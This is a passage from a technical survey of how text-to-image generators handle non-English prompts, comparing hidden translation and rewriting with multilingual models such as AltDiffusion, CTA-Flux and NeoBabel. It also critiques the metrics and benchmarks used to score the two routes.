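| Only the language | not given | not given |
| Only revision, in English | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.71 to 0.75 |

The ranges cover the three languages, and the distances compare descriptions of the images. The team concludes that revision has an effect separate from language. Changing the language and revising the prompt together moved the images a little further than revision alone, especially in SDXL.

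The size of each effect is harder to determine because the figure for language alone is missing. It is also unclear whether the distances were measured between the two sets of images or from the images for the plain English prompts. In the main test, unrevised prompts naming India already produced images at median distances of 0.78 in SDXL and 0.69 in FLUX.2 from the images with no place. The Swiss distances for revision are therefore large only if the unrevised English prompts produced images much closer to the starting point.

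Revision brought in "lederhosen" and "fondue", while the change of language was associated with words such as "billboard", "shrine" and "stovetop", which have little to do with Switzerland. If a Swiss user's German prompt passes through a hidden English rewriter, any fondue in the image probably comes from the rewriting, not the translation. The team didn't remove images that missed the meaning of the untranslated German, French or Italian prompt, so some of the language effect may simply reflect those failures.

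### When the prompt names no place

Every non-English prompt in WORLDVIEW named a place, so the audit can't measure how much of the setting implied by a prompt's language is lost in hidden translation. Measuring that would require prompts such as the Italian for "a living room" without "in Italy".

A small test from 2023 used prompts that didn't name a place. In *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation*, Jun asked ChatGPT for "an image of a man", "a woman" and "a person" in English, Korean, Mandarin, Burmese, Armenian and Zulu. She made 20 images for each prompt and language, 360 in all. ChatGPT didn't display the revised prompts, but it used their text as the file names of saved images.

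All the revised prompts were in English, but some still reflected the original language. More than half of those from Zulu mentioned an African person, compared with about a fifth of those from English. Prompts revised from Burmese often mentioned a Burmese person, but none revised from Korean mentioned a Korean person. For some languages, the rewriter thus kept part of the setting implied by the original language, which an accurate translation of "a person" wouldn't do. Jun could only guess at how the language influenced the text.

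She also tried "an image of a person" in Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL. Both models were more likely to produce landscapes when the prompt wasn't in English, and the Armenian prompt in Stable Diffusion produced what looked like carpet patterns. DALL-E 3 drew people in all six languages. In 2023, hidden translation could therefore determine whether a user got a portrait with unrequested details or an image without a person.

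The systems have changed since both tests. OpenAI removed DALL-E 3 from its API on 12 May 2026, according to Notebookcheck, and released GPT-Image 2.6 on 4 November, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The finding that every revised prompt was in English therefore describes two services that developers can no longer use in the same way. GPT-Image 1.5, which often kept the original language, may be closer to current practice.

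### Showing, switching off or changing the revision

The simplest remedy is to show the revised prompt before generating the image. Google's console for Imagen had a version of this, in which users who pressed "Help me write" could read and edit the expanded prompt. Someone who saw "snow-dusted buildings" could delete "snow-dusted" before the prompt reached the generator.

Showing users the revised English prompt helps less if they can't read English. A service could translate it back, but that might hide important mistakes. Suppose a Chinese prompt for a lifting machine becomes "crane" in English. The back-translation might happen to choose the machine again, and the user would approve a prompt from which the generator then draws a bird. It would be safer to explain briefly, in the user's language, what each ambiguous English word is supposed to mean.

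Letting users switch revision off gives them more control, but a single switch also turns off changes they may want to keep. It could remove the unwanted fondue but also send untranslated Finnish to an English-only model. It could also bring back problems the rewriter was meant to correct, such as DALL-E 3's tendency to draw young white women. Separate settings for translation and added detail would avoid the translation problem. A user could then ask for a faithful English translation with no embellishment, or keep the added detail but forbid changes to people and places.

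Rewriting in the original language avoids the ambiguity of words like "crane" and lets the user check the revised prompt. It works only if the image model handles that language well, so it would have been a poor choice for Imagen. It seems the best default for a model with a strong multilingual encoder, although the rewriter can still add clichés. GPT-Image kept many prompts in their original language, and its rewriter still produced the 0.55 flattening score for Finland in Swedish. Urman and colleagues analysed its English and non-English revisions together, but they released the revised prompts, so other researchers could compare the two groups to see whether rewriting in Finnish adds less snow than rewriting in English.

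## Generators trained to take prompts in many languages

A service can rewrite a Finnish prompt in Finnish only if its image model can use Finnish prompts. Developers have built image models that accept prompts in languages other than English by training a multilingual text encoder to imitate an English one (*Alt Diffusion*, Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by adding an adapter to an English generator (*CTA-Flux*), or by training a whole generator on captions in several languages (NeoBabel, Derakhshani and colleagues).

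| | AltDiffusion | CTA-Flux | NeoBabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FLUX.1-dev | Gemma-2, a language model |
| Prompt languages | 18 | Chinese and English | 6 |
| What processes the prompt | XLM-R, trained to imitate OpenCLIP | Qwen2.5-VL for Chinese, T5 for English | the same network that makes the image |
| What stays frozen | the new encoder, once trained | the original generator and both text encoders | nothing in the main network |
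| Source of non-English captions | the web | mostly in-house Chinese collections | machine translation from English |

English teaches the other languages in all three, though in different ways.

### An encoder that imitates an English one

AltDiffusion's developers replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which came from OpenCLIP, with the multilingual XLM-R. To train it they used pairs of equivalent prompts, one in English ($s_{\text{en}}$) and one in another language ($s$). OpenCLIP's encoder $E$ processed the English prompt, XLM-R ($E'$) processed the other, and training reduced the distance between the results:

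$$\left\lVert W E'(s) - E(s_{\text{en}}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $W$ is a small network that brings both vectors to the same length. The method is called knowledge distillation because one model's output serves as the correct answer for another. This step needs no images. In effect, XLM-R learns to map a Spanish sentence to the vector of its English equivalent without producing any English words.

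The comparison uses a single vector for each sentence, while the image model receives one for every token. This is probably why the image model also needed more training. Ye and colleagues froze the new encoder and first retrained only the parts of cross-attention that compute keys and values, where the text enters the image model. Then they trained the whole image model on larger, more attractive pictures. The two stages took about 19 days on 64 GPUs. The captions came from LAION, with 2.3 billion in English and 1.8 billion in other languages.

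The team compared AltDiffusion with the original Stable Diffusion 2.1, which received each prompt in English after the open translator NLLB had translated it. One test used 7,000 captioned pictures per language and measured how similar each generated image was to its prompt. Another used 50 prompts per language about local paintings, literature, festivals, food, clothes and landmarks. For each prompt, three people who knew the culture chose the better image, and a tie counted as half a win for each generator.

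| Language | Similarity, AltDiffusion | Similarity, translation route | Wins for AltDiffusion, cultural prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.324 | 0.322 | – |
| German | 0.359 | 0.347 | 70% |
| French | 0.357 | 0.341 | 53% |
| Chinese | 0.350 | 0.317 | 77% |
| Hindi | 0.338 | 0.311 | 52% |
| Turkish | 0.347 | 0.315 | 51% |
| Spanish | 0.357 | 0.260 | 55% |
| Thai | 0.353 | 0.240 | 65% |

English serves as a control because those prompts needed no translation. The two generators are almost equal there, so AltDiffusion's lead in other languages doesn't come from a general improvement in matching prompts. Spanish is among the easier languages to translate into English, so its drop to 0.260 looks more like a fault in that run than a normal effect of translation. The translation route had the better FID in every language except Spanish, so its pictures as a group were usually closer to real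 photographs.

With only 50 cultural prompts per language, a share of 51% or 53% is indistinguishable from a tie. But AltDiffusion came out ahead in all 17 languages other than English, which would be unlikely by chance alone. Its clearest wins were in Chinese and Japanese. Given a Chinese prompt for a landscape by the painter Zhang Daqian, it produced an image in a traditional Chinese style, while translating the prompt into English first led to an oil painting. Translators can also get names wrong, and Ye and colleagues point out that the name of another painter, Qi Baishi, can come out as "white stone".

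Differences in the prompts explain most of the apparent conflict between these wins and the finding by Ventura and colleagues that AltDiffusion drifts towards American or German scenes. "A landscape by Zhang Daqian" includes a culture-specific name that AltDiffusion could learn from Chinese web captions, while "a wedding" mentions nothing local.

(Hindi is among the 18 languages, although Holtermann and colleagues describe AltDiffusion as untrained on Hindi. They may have tested an earlier version with fewer languages.)

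### A Chinese branch on an English generator

Users of popular open image generators share add-ons, such as small files that teach a particular drawing style, and these may stop working well if the model is retrained. *CTA-Flux* therefore leaves every parameter of FLUX.1-dev unchanged and trains only a new branch for Chinese.

A frozen Qwen model turns the Chinese prompt into vectors. New layers in each block of the generator then turn these vectors into extra keys and values for attention, alongside those from the image and the English prompt. A region of the picture can then draw on Chinese words in the same way as English ones. The English prompt was an empty string during training, because the generator already handled English well and could otherwise have relied on it without using the new layers.

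The Chinese vectors supply keys and values but no queries, so they can influence the picture without changing in response to it. In a short training trial, the FID (lower is better) was 277 when the developers let the Chinese vectors update and 82 when they didn't. They suspect that the updating vectors were picking up meaningless signals from the empty English prompt.

Training combines the usual loss for image generation with a second term that pulls the vectors of a Chinese caption towards those of its English equivalent, both on average over the sentence and at each position. This term is relaxed once the difference falls below a threshold, so that the Chinese text can keep some differences from the English. Another short trial tested this design.

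| Training signal | FID |
|---|---|
| Image generation only | 93.1 |
| With alignment to English | 58.9 |
| With alignment that relaxes below the threshold | 53.5 |

Most of the gain thus came from imitating English, with a smaller part coming from limiting that imitation. After this stage, the developers trained the branch on Chinese data alone, including data on local holidays, food and clothing. They used about a billion image-text pairs in total, roughly 60% of them Chinese.

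On standard photo captions, the finished system had an FID of 20.57 with Chinese prompts, while the unmodified FLUX.1 had 16.39 with English ones. The comparison omits the most obvious alternative, translating the Chinese prompts into English and giving them to the unmodified FLUX.1. By these figures, translation would give better picture quality unless it raised FLUX.1's FID by more than 4.18. That large an increase seems unlikely for ordinary captions, so the case for the adapter has to rest on prompts that translate poorly.

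*CTA-Flux* does show examples of such prompts. For instance, 鹤, the Chinese word for the bird, produces a crane with feathers and avoids the ambiguity of the English "crane", which can also mean a machine. The paper's numerical test of culture is less convincing. The developers generated pictures from culturally neutral prompts and measured how similar the pictures were to the words "Chinese" and "Caucasian".

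| Subject | Generator | Similarity to "Chinese" | Similarity to "Caucasian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | FLUX.1 | 2.00 | 4.18 |
| People | CTA-Flux | 2.34 | 5.22 |
| Architecture | FLUX.1 | 3.67 | 5.83 |
| Architecture | CTA-Flux | 3.15 | 5.32 |

The developers conclude that their system leans more towards Chinese culture, but for people, the similarity to "Caucasian" rose three times as much as the similarity to "Chinese". For buildings, the similarity to "Chinese" fell, and it is unclear what "Caucasian" means when applied to a building.

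The developers got the best results by giving the new branch the Chinese prompt and the original generator an English version at the same time. Li, Chang and colleagues had found something similar in 2023 with an adapter that combined a prompt with its translations. Anyone who already has a translator may therefore not need to choose between translating a prompt and using it in its original language.

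### One network for text and pictures

To build NeoBabel, Derakhshani and colleagues trained Gemma-2, which had already learned many languages from text, to generate images. They did not start from an English image generator.

They first needed a way to write a picture as tokens. An existing image tokeniser divides a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and assigns each cell one of 8,192 codes. The team added these codes to Gemma-2's token list, so a caption and its picture could form one sequence. In training, they hid some of the image tokens at random and had the network predict them. If $t$ is the caption, $i_*$ the picture with its gaps, and $J$ the set of hidden positions, training maximises

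$$\sum_{j \in J} \log p(i_j \mid t, i_*)$$

The training loss includes no text tokens, so a Persian caption can lower it only by helping to predict the picture. This ties the words directly to visual content. Because the language model also changes during training, it can adapt its handling of Persian to the task. BLIP3-o, by contrast, keeps its multilingual language model frozen and learns image generation from English data.

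Training ran in five stages, beginning with translated labels for single objects and ending with long captions and larger pictures. Different stages helped with different kinds of prompt. On m-DPG, which uses long descriptions, most of the improvement came when the team added tens of millions of captions, which raised the average score from 0.14 to 0.58. On m-GenEval, whose short prompts test counts, colours and positions, the score was only 0.17 after that stage. Its next big gain, of 0.52, came with higher resolution and carefully selected training examples.

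NeoBabel's final average on m-GenEval was 0.75 across the six languages, compared with 0.64 for the larger BLIP3-o model. Both scored 0.83 in English. NeoBabel's lead was only 0.03 in Chinese but reached 0.3 in the low-resource languages, Hindi and Persian. The generators differ in other ways too, but this pattern would be expected if multilingual captions were the main cause of the lead, because Hindi and Persian are the languages in which a language model's ability is least likely to carry over to image generation by itself.

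NeoBabel also handles prompts that mix languages, which many bilingual people do when they write. Its developers translated half of each English prompt and compared the resulting image with the one generated from the full English prompt. The average similarity was 0.82 when the English half came first and 0.81 when it came second. No other generator tested scored above 0.76. In one example, a description of a corgi in a hat and sunglasses begins in English, continues in Dutch and ends in French.

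### Translated captions, English-language sources

NeoBabel depends heavily on translators, although Derakhshani and colleagues present it as an alternative to translation. As with Translate Train in the 2023 experiment, the translators are used before training, to turn English captions into Hindi rather than Hindi prompts into English.

The advantages are also the same. The user doesn't wait for a translator, and an occasional misused word in a caption does less harm because other captions use that word correctly.

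For most of the collections, the team used InternVL, an image-description model, to write a detailed English caption for each picture. They discarded captions that were too short, too long, not clearly English or a poor match for the picture. NLLB translated the captions for the early stages of training, and one of Google's Gemini models translated the smaller collection for the last stages.

| Collection | Original pairs | Pairs after expansion | Caption languages |
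|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (object labels) | 1 million | 6 million | six |
| CC12M | 12 million | 12 million | English |
| SA-1B | 10 million | 10 million | English |
| LAION-Aesthetic | 12 million | 72 million | six |
| JourneyDB (made by Midjourney) | 4 million | 24 million | six |
| BLIP3-o Instruct | 0.06 million | 0.36 million | six |
| Total | 39 million | 124 million | |

The expansion added about 85 million translated captions, about 17 million in each of five new languages, but no new pictures. Every translated caption is for a picture that also has an English caption, so the Hindi captions describe the same weddings, kitchens and streets as the English ones. Another image generator made 4 million of the pictures.

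Derakhshani and colleagues use the Dutch word *gezellig* to argue against translating prompts, but training on translated captions can also change the word's meaning. InternVL would probably describe a *gezellig* room as "cosy", and a translator could well turn "cosy" into *gezellig*. The network would then learn the Dutch word from pictures captioned "cosy" in English, whether or not they show people together. A Dutch user who prompts NeoBabel directly might get much the same room as someone who translated the word first.

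A name can also be lost during captioning. At an Iranian wedding, the couple often sit before a *sofreh aghd*, a cloth laid with a mirror, candles and sweets. InternVL's caption may include only a decorated table with a mirror and candles. The Persian translation of that caption would be accurate but lack the term that almost any Persian speaker would use.

An Iranian photographer's caption for the same picture would probably include the name, and a collection gathered from Persian websites is more likely to contain the picture. AltDiffusion's 1.8 billion non-English web captions are closer to this kind of caption, although it is the older generator. But many web captions are short, careless or unrelated to the picture, and some languages have very few of them. Derakhshani and colleagues rewrote the web captions partly because they were noisy. The best training set would probably combine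 both methods, with local pictures, detailed descriptions and native speakers to supply the names.

NeoBabel may still preserve more local meaning than its data suggest, because Gemma-2 learned Dutch and Persian from ordinary text. The published tests can't show whether it does. Both m-GenEval and m-DPG consist of translated English prompts, and the team's measure of consistency between languages gives higher scores to pictures that resemble those generated from English prompts.

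### Knowledge that a plain prompt doesn't activate

Even multilingual generators often produce neutral or English-looking pictures. Shi and colleagues attribute this to weak activation of knowledge that the generators already have. In November 2025, they looked for that knowledge inside two generators, AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion. PEA-Diffusion attaches a small trained adapter to an English generator.

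Their search began with pairs of prompts, one with a cultural description, such as "an Italian building", and one with only the noun. For each layer $l$ of the text encoder, they measured the attention between the cultural words and the noun, and averaged the difference over $N$ pairs:

$$\Delta \text{CA}(l) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \text{CA}(P_{\text{cult},i},\, l) - \text{CA}(P_{\text{noun},i},\, l) \right]$$

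The difference peaked at layer 14 in AltDiffusion and layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion. (A prompt with only a noun has no cultural words, so it isn't obvious what the second term measures. The peak may mostly show where the encoder connects a description to its noun.)

Within that layer, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a tangle of activity as a larger set of units of which only a few are active at once. Each unit $m$ got the score

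$$\text{WFS}(m) = f(m)\,\mu(m)$$

where $f$ is how often the unit is active for prompts with cultural words and $\mu$ is how strongly. The team kept the highest-scoring units and removed any that also responded strongly to the plain nouns. For each culture, only a few units stood out, and the units differed between cultures. The paper calls them neurons, although they belong to the autoencoder's description of the layer.

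The team switched the units off to test whether they mattered, then tried two remedies. The amplifier needs no training and multiplies the activity of the chosen units by $1 + \lambda$, with $\lambda$ around 6 or 7. The enhancer is a small module in the same layer, trained on real photographs from the relevant region to reduce the pixel-by-pixel difference between each photograph and the generated picture. The table shows how often two vision-language models identified the correct region out of 15.

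| Condition | AltDiffusion | PEA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| Plain prompt, random units amplified | 20.4% | 21.0% |
| Plain prompt, cultural units amplified | 30.1% | 33.9% |
| Plain prompt, trained enhancer | 32.7% | 36.6% |
| Culture described in the prompt | 44.4% | 35.6% |
| Culture described, cultural units off | 12.0% | 7.7% |

Switching off the same number of random units as a control lowered the score by only two or three points, which is good evidence that the method found units with a real connection to culture. The team also kept an English prompt and the starting noise fixed while activating the units for China, Japan, Italy, Germany and Ukraine in turn. The pictures changed style to match, so both generators could produce something recognisable for each country.

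But weak activation probably isn't the whole explanation. Even when the prompt described the culture, more than half of the pictures from either generator didn't show the right region clearly enough. The judge's mistakes weren't the main cause, since it chose correctly 92% of the time in a separate test with real photographs. Some of the knowledge must be missing or too crude, as it was for banku and the jebena.

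For PEA-Diffusion, the trained enhancer did about as well as describing the culture in the prompt. For AltDiffusion, describing the culture worked clearly better. A translator that adds "Italian" can therefore match or beat both remedies without access to the generator's internals. The remedies are still useful when the prompt doesn't name a place, and they also work on captions from outside the team's own collection. On 100 such captions, the enhancer raised recognition from 15% to 35% for PEA-Diffusion and to 32% for AltDiffusion.

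The enhancer trained for 2,000 steps on one picture at a time, so it used at most 2,000 photographs. These were local, although their captions were partly machine-translated, as NeoBabel's were. This suggests that developers could improve the implied setting with little effort by choosing different pictures, even before anyone writes better captions.

Both remedies also require someone to decide which culture belongs to a language. The collection behind the experiment appears to treat French as a language of parts of Africa, so the results might surprise a user in Paris, as the usual results surprise a user in Dakar. Strengthening the amplification also stops helping at some point. Recognition for PEA-Diffusion peaked at 36% with $\lambda = 7$ and fell to 33% at 8.

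### Chinese and English in the leading systems of 2026

AltDiffusion, PEA-Diffusion and NeoBabel are research models, and most people use much larger commercial systems. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of those systems across two languages, and it appears to be the test behind Tongyi Lab's ranking of current generators. It has 1,000 prompts, each in Chinese and English versions with the same meaning. Language models drafted the two versions together, and professional artists rejected or rewrote weak ones. An automatic judge, trained on the ratings of 80 art-school graduates, scores each picture on 56 criteria.

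GPT Image 2 came first among 18 generators in both languages, scoring 64.7 out of 100 for Chinese prompts and 65.2 for English. That half-point gap is small compared with the 16.5 points between the best and worst generators in Chinese, so the leader, at least, does about as well in Chinese as in English. Lower down, the generators fall into the same five groups in both languages, and the only change of order within a group is that GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2.0 swap second and third place.

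The generators differ far more in how well they write text inside a picture. Only a few systems, including GPT Image 2, Seedream 5.0 and Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, stay above 60 on accurate lettering and on a criterion called "cross-lingual generation", while weaker ones often score below 35. A Chinese prompt for a shop sign may therefore still fail, and translating the prompt wouldn't help much, since the sign has to be in Chinese either way.

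Because the two versions of each prompt have the same meaning, *Qwen-Image-Bench* gives little information about words or settings that only one language has. For *WeGenBench*, a test from Tencent, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead collected 2,000 Chinese and 2,000 English prompts separately, to reflect what each group of users asks for. In the part about general pictures, portraits make up 19.7% of the Chinese prompts and cultural subjects 9.7%, while no subject exceeds 11% in English. The Chinese prompts more often specify a style or a complicated interaction, while the English ones are more often short or specify what the picture should leave out.

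This makes *WeGenBench* a better guide for a Chinese user choosing between generators. It can't measure the effect of language, because a lower score in Chinese might be due to harder prompts. To compare translating with prompting in Chinese fairly, someone would have to translate its Chinese prompts into English and run both versions on the same generator.

### Which languages can do without translation

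Users of the leading commercial systems no longer seem to need to translate ordinary Chinese descriptions into English first, though a service may still rewrite the prompt in English internally.

French and Dutch are close behind, though the evidence comes from open generators. NeoBabel's m-DPG scores in both languages, and the French scores on PaMuk-Bench, the seven-language test by Gheorghe and colleagues, leave very little room for translation to improve results. The drop is larger for Danish and Romanian prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5, so translating them is still worthwhile for that generator.

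With an open generator, the case for translating first is clearest for Hindi and Arabic, unless the developers adjust the text encoder as Gheorghe and colleagues did. That adjustment took only a few thousand prompts per language, whereas AltDiffusion's developers used billions of captions. But it again trains the encoder to imitate English, so a Hindi prompt would lose the setting it implies, much as it does in translation.

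Much less is known about how commercial systems handle these languages. The Hindi and Thai tests by Lyu and colleagues measured social values, so a Hindi speaker can't use them to predict how many details a picture will get right. Google's list of recommended languages for Nano Banana includes no scores. Even for widely used languages such as Spanish, German and Japanese, no one can say that the gap has closed without repeating the *Qwen-Image-Bench* comparison.

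The most direct evidence for Basque is still Reviriego and Merino-Gómez's 2022 test of five captions. A current system may handle all five well, either directly or through a translator its developers added.

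## How the two routes are scored, and where the scores mislead

Researchers can judge a few dozen images by eye, but later tests produced thousands, so for most of these tests they used another model to score the images. Either the scoring model or the choice of test prompts can make one route look better than users would find it.

### Similarity to the prompt

The most common alignment score is the cosine between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for a text. If $v(x)$ is the vector of image $x$ and $t(u)$ that of text $u$, then

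$$\text{score}(x, u) = \cos(v(x),\, t(u))$$

The score depends heavily on which text the tester uses as $u$. Suppose a user asks in Chinese for the lifting machine (起重机), and the translator writes "crane".

| Text used for scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| The Chinese prompt | CLIP learned mostly from English captions, so the score may have little to do with the picture |
| The translation, "crane" | A picture of a bird scores about as well as one of the machine |
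| A careful English version, "a construction crane" | The score works here, but somebody has to write this text, and some terms have no English version |

Scoring images against the translated prompt favours the translation route, because the score measures how well the generator followed the English text and does not account for mistakes in the translation.

A multilingual version of CLIP can score an image against the original prompt, at least in major languages. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) compared such scores with human rankings of image captions. For the best scorer, the correlation was 0.84 in English and 0.83 in Chinese, with German, French, Spanish and Portuguese in between. But the non-English captions were machine-translated from English, so they probably contained few culture-specific terms.

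A scorer can also misjudge the picture itself. Holtermann and colleagues used CLIP to choose between two English captions for each image. One named the culture in the prompt, and the other named the culture associated with the prompt's language. CLIP's choices matched those of human raters 78% of the time overall, slightly more often than the team's own score, which compares images only with other images. But CLIP did worse than the image-only score for prompts in every non-European language. All the captions were in English, so foreign text can't explain this. CLIP probably represents pictures of some cultures less accurately.

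Clichés can raise the score too. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) tested six generators on 576 social activities from 16 countries. For "elephant, ant, man", an Indonesian hand game like rock-paper-scissors, CLIP scored a picture with real elephants higher than a more faithful one. Overall, similarity scores like CLIP's rose with exaggeration, while human ratings fell. If the direct route fills a picture for a Hindi wedding prompt with saris and marigolds, that picture may therefore score higher on similarity to "an Indian wedding" than a more believable one.

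### Questions for a vision-language model

Another method turns the prompt into questions, such as "Is the ceiling low?", and has a vision-language model answer them from the picture. This gives more detail than a single similarity score, but questions written from the translation have the same weakness as the scoring text. If the picture shows the bird, the model will answer yes to "Does the picture show a crane?" even if the original prompt meant the machine.

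*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked how reliable such answers are. Its prompts require general knowledge, such as how a lens bends light, and a picture passes only if every required answer is correct. The judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, agreed with people on 94.5% of single questions and 88.1% of whole pictures, but missed about a fifth of the errors people had marked. It was given background facts and visual cues for each question, and was less accurate without them. A judge asked whether a plate holds banku would likewise need a description of banku, and it may well be less accurate on local customs than on optics.

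Malakouti and colleagues use a vision-language model only to describe what is in the picture. They have language models list the details that people would expect of an activity in a given country, covering background, clothing, objects, actions and layout. For a meal at home in Iran, the list can allow both a table and a cloth on the floor. If $A$ is the share of expected details that appear, $H$ the share of details in the picture that match nothing on the list, and $X$ the amount of exaggeration, the score is

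$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{A + (1-H) + (1-X)}{3}$$

This score had a 27% higher correlation with human judgements than a model's direct ratings of the picture, but it still depends on CLIP-type similarity. The team measured exaggeration as how much more a generated picture resembles a stereotype than real photographs do, and used CLIP to select those photographs.

### People who know the culture

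Human raters can notice things that nobody wrote into a prompt or a checklist. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia et al., 2025) recruited raters who were born in one of ten countries, held its nationality and had spent most of their childhood there. Raters for every country except China also had to still live there. Three raters judged each of 3,637 images against both what the prompt stated and what someone from the culture would take for granted. For example, a prompt for vows at a Hindu wedding doesn't mention the sacred fire, but someone from the culture would expect to see it.

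Raters judged that the images fell short 44% of the time. They found a stated detail missing or wrong in 68% of these cases and an unstated one in 49%, with some images failing on both. The remaining 32% of failures involved only unstated expectations. A checklist made from the words of the prompt would have missed these failures, which make up about 14% of all judgements.

Automatic scores correlated poorly with these ratings, and a judge model's reasons for its scores often differed from the raters' reasons. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) tests a scorer built for unstated expectations on pairs of the same images. The scorer is counted as correct on a pair if it gives the higher score to the picture that fits the culture better. This resembles choosing between the two routes, but the better picture in a pair may still be poor.

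Human ratings also have limits. Agreement on how well a picture matched its prompt was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences in experience, since two people from Delhi may have attended very different weddings. A language model also wrote the prompts in English, setting each scene in a particular culture, so the ratings don't compare translated prompts with native-language ones. If raters in such a comparison saw only the English translation, they couldn't tell what the translator had dropped.

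### Consistency between languages

Some tests compare the pictures for different languages with each other. Derakhshani and colleagues call their measure Cross-Lingual Consistency (CLC). For a prompt $p$, let $R_p$ be the images from its English version and $T_p$ the images from all the other languages. If $f(x)$ is the vector that an image encoder computes for image $x$, then

$$\text{CLC}_p = \frac{1}{|R_p|\,|T_p|} \sum_{x_i \in R_p} \sum_{x_j \in T_p} \cos\left(f(x_i),\, f(x_j)\right)$$

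The overall score is the average over all prompts. The formula uses no text, so a scorer's weakness in Hindi doesn't affect the result. But it also doesn't measure whether a picture is right, so a generator that made the same picture of a white wedding for all six languages would score 1, the maximum.

Suppose that two pictures of Western weddings have an average similarity of 0.8, and that a Western wedding and an Indian, Iranian or Chinese one have a similarity of 0.6. A generator that draws varied Western weddings in every language scores 0.8. Another draws local weddings for Hindi, Persian and Chinese and Western ones for French and Dutch. It scores

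$$\frac{3 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8}{5} = 0.68$$

The second generator scores 0.12 lower for doing what many users would want, while NeoBabel's published lead over the larger BLIP3-o on the same measure is only 0.02 (0.79 against 0.77).

The formula also favours translating first. With perfect translations, the "foreign" images come from the same distribution as the English ones, and they are usually identical if they also start from the same noise. The direct route can score higher than perfect translation only in unusual cases, such as when its images vary less.

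Lack of variety may also have raised NeoBabel's scores. Its lead over BLIP3-o grows to 0.16 (0.61 against 0.45) with DINOv2, an image encoder that responds more to layout. Derakhshani and colleagues take this as evidence of better alignment between languages, but NeoBabel could also be composing every picture of a given scene in much the same way. Comparing its English images of the same scene with each other would help settle the question. CoCo-CroLa, the noun test by Saxon and Wang, includes this comparison in its English column.

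CLC is more reasonable for the prompts the team used. These describe scenes in detail, down to the ivy around a glass bottle, so they leave little for the language to imply. It would be a poor measure for a prompt as short as "a wedding", where the language could imply much of the scene.

Shi and colleagues use "cultural consistency" to mean nearly the opposite, that an image fits the culture of the prompt's language. The generator that draws a white wedding for everyone would score badly on their measure. *MMA-ASIA* (2025), which tests how models answer questions, defines consistency as giving the same output in every language "irrespective of answer correctness". A claim that a generator is "consistent across languages" therefore means little without a definition.

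### Test prompts that began in English

Most tests that compare languages use parallel prompts, and most of those prompts, including the ones in m-DPG and PaMuk-Bench, were originally in English.

Let $s_{\text{en}}$ be the English original and $B$ the translator who prepared the test. The user's prompt is then $B(s_{\text{en}})$, and the translation route sends the generator

$$T(B(s_{\text{en}})) \approx s_{\text{en}}$$

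The test started from English prompts, so an English sentence with exactly the right meaning exists for each one, and a competent translator will often find it again. If the original was "a cosy room" and the Dutch version says *gezellig*, translating that back to "cosy" restores the original perfectly. But if a Dutch speaker had started from *gezellig*, translating it as "cosy" would have lost some of the meaning.

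Such prompts also contain few terms that English lacks, because someone captioning a photograph in English won't mention banku unless they know the name. Correcting the translations by hand makes the test fairer to the direct route, which would otherwise suffer from clumsy or wrong prompts, but it also makes the prompts easier to translate back into English. Tests of this kind therefore tend to underestimate $\delta$, the points that translation loses.

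A test made only of difficult terms has the opposite fault. If $q$ is the share of difficult prompts in ordinary use, the average loss is

$$\delta = q\,\delta_{\text{hard}} + (1-q)\,\delta_{\text{easy}}$$

Suppose translation causes a loss of 0.30 on difficult prompts and 0.03 on the rest. In WeGenBench, 9.7% of the Chinese prompts for general pictures were about cultural subjects. If we take $q$, the share of difficult prompts, as 0.1, the average loss is 0.057. A test of difficult terms alone would give 0.30, about five times as much, and a test of prompts originally written in English would give 0.03. For BLIP3-o in French, translation stops helping at a loss of 0.19, so it would look harmful on the first test and helpful on the second. The 0.30 and 0.03 are invented, but the average depends on $q$ whenever the two losses differ.

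### Translation errors in CoCo-CroLa

Mistakes in the test prompts are a separate problem. CoCo-CroLa used commercial systems to translate its list of 193 nouns and checked word senses against BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. *Lost in Translation?* (Saxon, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed three of the translated lists and found possible errors in 4.7% of the Spanish words, 8.8% of the Chinese and 12.9% of the Japanese.

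The team sorted the translation errors by type. In the most serious type, the translator picked the wrong sense of the English word, or a word that usually means something else in the other language. The remaining types were ambiguous words, uncommon words, words of the wrong formality, and misleading transliterations. They then generated new pictures from the corrected words. The table shows how much the similarity to the English pictures changed, on a scale where identical pictures score 100.

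| English word | Word in the list | Correction | AltDiffusion | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tent | Spanish *tienda*, usually "shop" | *tienda de acampar* | +35 | −1 |
| suit | Chinese 适合, "to be suitable" | 西装 | +32 | −5 |
| milk | Japanese 乳, which can mean "breast" | 牛乳 | +21 | 0 |
| table | Chinese 表, a table of figures | 桌子 | +20 | +4 |
| rock | Japanese ロック, rock music | 岩 | +10 | −3 |
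| bike | Japanese バイク, a motorcycle | 自転車 | +2 | −2 |
| sandwich | Spanish *emparedado*, a less common word | *sándwich* | +33 | +53 |

Correcting translations that used the wrong sense of a word helped AltDiffusion, which handles all three languages. It did little for Stable Diffusion 2.1, except with *sándwich*, which is nearly the English word. Saxon and colleagues conclude that a correct translation helps only if the generator can handle the language.

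To test the idea on more data, they introduced errors in German, Indonesian and Hebrew by swapping words within each list, for example replacing the Indonesian word for "eye" with the word for "teacher". Again, the better a generator handled a language, the more closely its improvement followed the size of the correction.

In the "bike" row, AltDiffusion drew motorcycles for the original word, but the score hardly changed because CLIP's vectors for motorcycles and bicycles are very similar. A wrong picture can therefore score well if it has roughly the right shape.

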